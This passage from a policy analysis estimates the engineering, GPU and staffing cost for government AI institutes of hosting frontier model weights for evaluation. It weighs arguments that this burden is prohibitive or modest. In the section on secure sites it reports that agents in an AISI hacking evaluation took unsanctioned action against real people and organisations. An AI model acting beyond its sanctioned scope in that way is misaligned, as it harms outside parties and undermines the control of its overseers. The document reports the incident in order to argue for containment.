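The table includes the open-weight model only for comparison, since its weights don't have to be returned. For a closed model, the order of the work matters more than the total amount. If the developer sends its serving code a month early, the team can do most of the set-up with random weights before the 30 days begin, and would then need only a few days to load and check the real weights.

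More GPUs can shorten the tests but not the set-up. At the slower speed, ten passes in nine days would take about 150 GPUs, only two or three times as many as the closed GPU model may need anyway. The cost would hardly change, because the total GPU-hours stay the same. But that many GPUs are hard to find at short notice, especially in a building secure enough for the weights.

### Which assumptions matter most

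**Developer help** makes the largest difference. The undocumented model takes four to six times as many engineer-months as the closed GPU model, mostly because the team has to reconstruct things the developer already has. Small amounts of help also matter. If a set-up runs into 30 obscure faults and each takes two days to trace, the team loses about three engineer-months. With the right engineer from the developer on the phone, each fault might take an hour, and all 30 would take four working days.

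**AI coding agents** could reduce the work for the undocumented model if they have something to check their output against. Porting and kernel work make up 12 to 48 of its 16 to 61 engineer-months. If agents halve that portion, the total falls to between 10 and 37. If they make it seven times as fast, as Google's system did for its own migrations, the total falls to between 6 and 20 and the same team could finish in one to four months, which is close to the estimate for a closed GPU model.

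Agents can also help with the platform. In July 2026, AISI's engineers described using frontier models to look for security mistakes in their research systems.

Sharing infrastructure reduces delay more than it reduces the number of engineers needed. Platform and network work accounts for at most six engineer-months in any of the estimates. But a government that has to build its own machine room first could wait five months or more for the first GPUs and nearly two years for a large system. A small institute that can use another agency's secure cluster avoids that wait.

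**The arrival of new models** turns a project into a permanent job. Between April and September 2026, AISI published results on at least six recent models, or about one a month. NIST expects CAISI to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 on its current budget and eight with the increase, rising to 12 a year by 2029. If every report required a new set-up, the hosting work alone would need this many full-time engineers:

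| Models a year | Supported open-weight | Closed GPU, with code and help | Undocumented TPU or Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.8–4.5 | 5–20 |
| 8 | 0.4–1.3 | 1.7–9 | 11–41 |
| 12 | 0.6–2 | 2.5–13.5 | 16–61 |

These figures are too high for a developer that keeps the same architecture across models, since the team can reuse its code. They are also too high for CAISI, which tests closed models through APIs. But they show that one or two engineers can keep up with open-weight models indefinitely, while running undocumented closed models would soon take more people than the 34 CAISI hopes to hire for all its work.

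### The argument that the burden is prohibitive

Staffing is a bigger part of the burden than money. A government would need a standing team of engineers who can write kernels and port models, and these are the people AI companies most want to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office found 27 technology specialists in two rounds of recruitment, for well over 100 responsibilities. Its new posts are open only to EU citizens and start with a one-year contract, which leaves little margin if a port takes as long as the upper estimates for some models. If a specialist leaves halfway through, the project loses much of the knowledge it depends on.

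The table also understates the cost because it leaves out a secure site. Even an experienced institute can misjudge what containment requires. AISI reported that during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It then tightened the security of its testing systems and said more work remained. If a government also holds the weights, a failure of this kind could expose them.

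At the high end, getting one undocumented model running would cost $5.8 million, well over a third of CAISI's funding for 2026, and that money could be spent on other work. The copy would be of doubtful accuracy and available only months after the model's release. For most hacking and science tests, an API with the safeguards turned off would give better results within days. On this view, a government should insist on good access to the developer's own system and have its engineers spend their time designing tests.

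This argument is strongest against weights that arrive without code or help. It is much weaker against a handover that includes the developer's serving engine, and it does not apply to research for which the developer refuses access.

### The argument that the burden is modest

CAISI, whose entire budget is around $15 million, has already served several of the largest open-weight models. By the estimates above, setting up another would cost at most about 1% of that budget. The upper estimate for a closed GPU model, $2 million, is a little over 2% of AISI's annual budget, and careful renting would reduce the cost considerably. A few dozen GPUs are enough, so no government needs to build a supercomputer like Isambard-AI for this work.

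Most of the expensive work can also be avoided. If the law or the agreement requires the developer to hand over its serving code, settings and reference outputs, nobody has to get the model running without documentation. Porting the model is usually unnecessary too, because the leading developers already have GPU versions of their models.

Much of the remaining work, such as building a secure network, happens only once, which is probably the main reason Microsoft installed GPT-5.2 so much faster than GPT-4. Coding agents are also improving quickly, and most of the low estimate for an undocumented model is the cost of the people they assist.

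This argument's weak point is its reliance on the developer's cooperation. The developer's code may arrive late or omit a component that only its own engineers know about. The government would discover the omission by trying to run the model, after the 30 days had begun, and with five hosting engineers it could not easily tell an honest oversight from obstruction.
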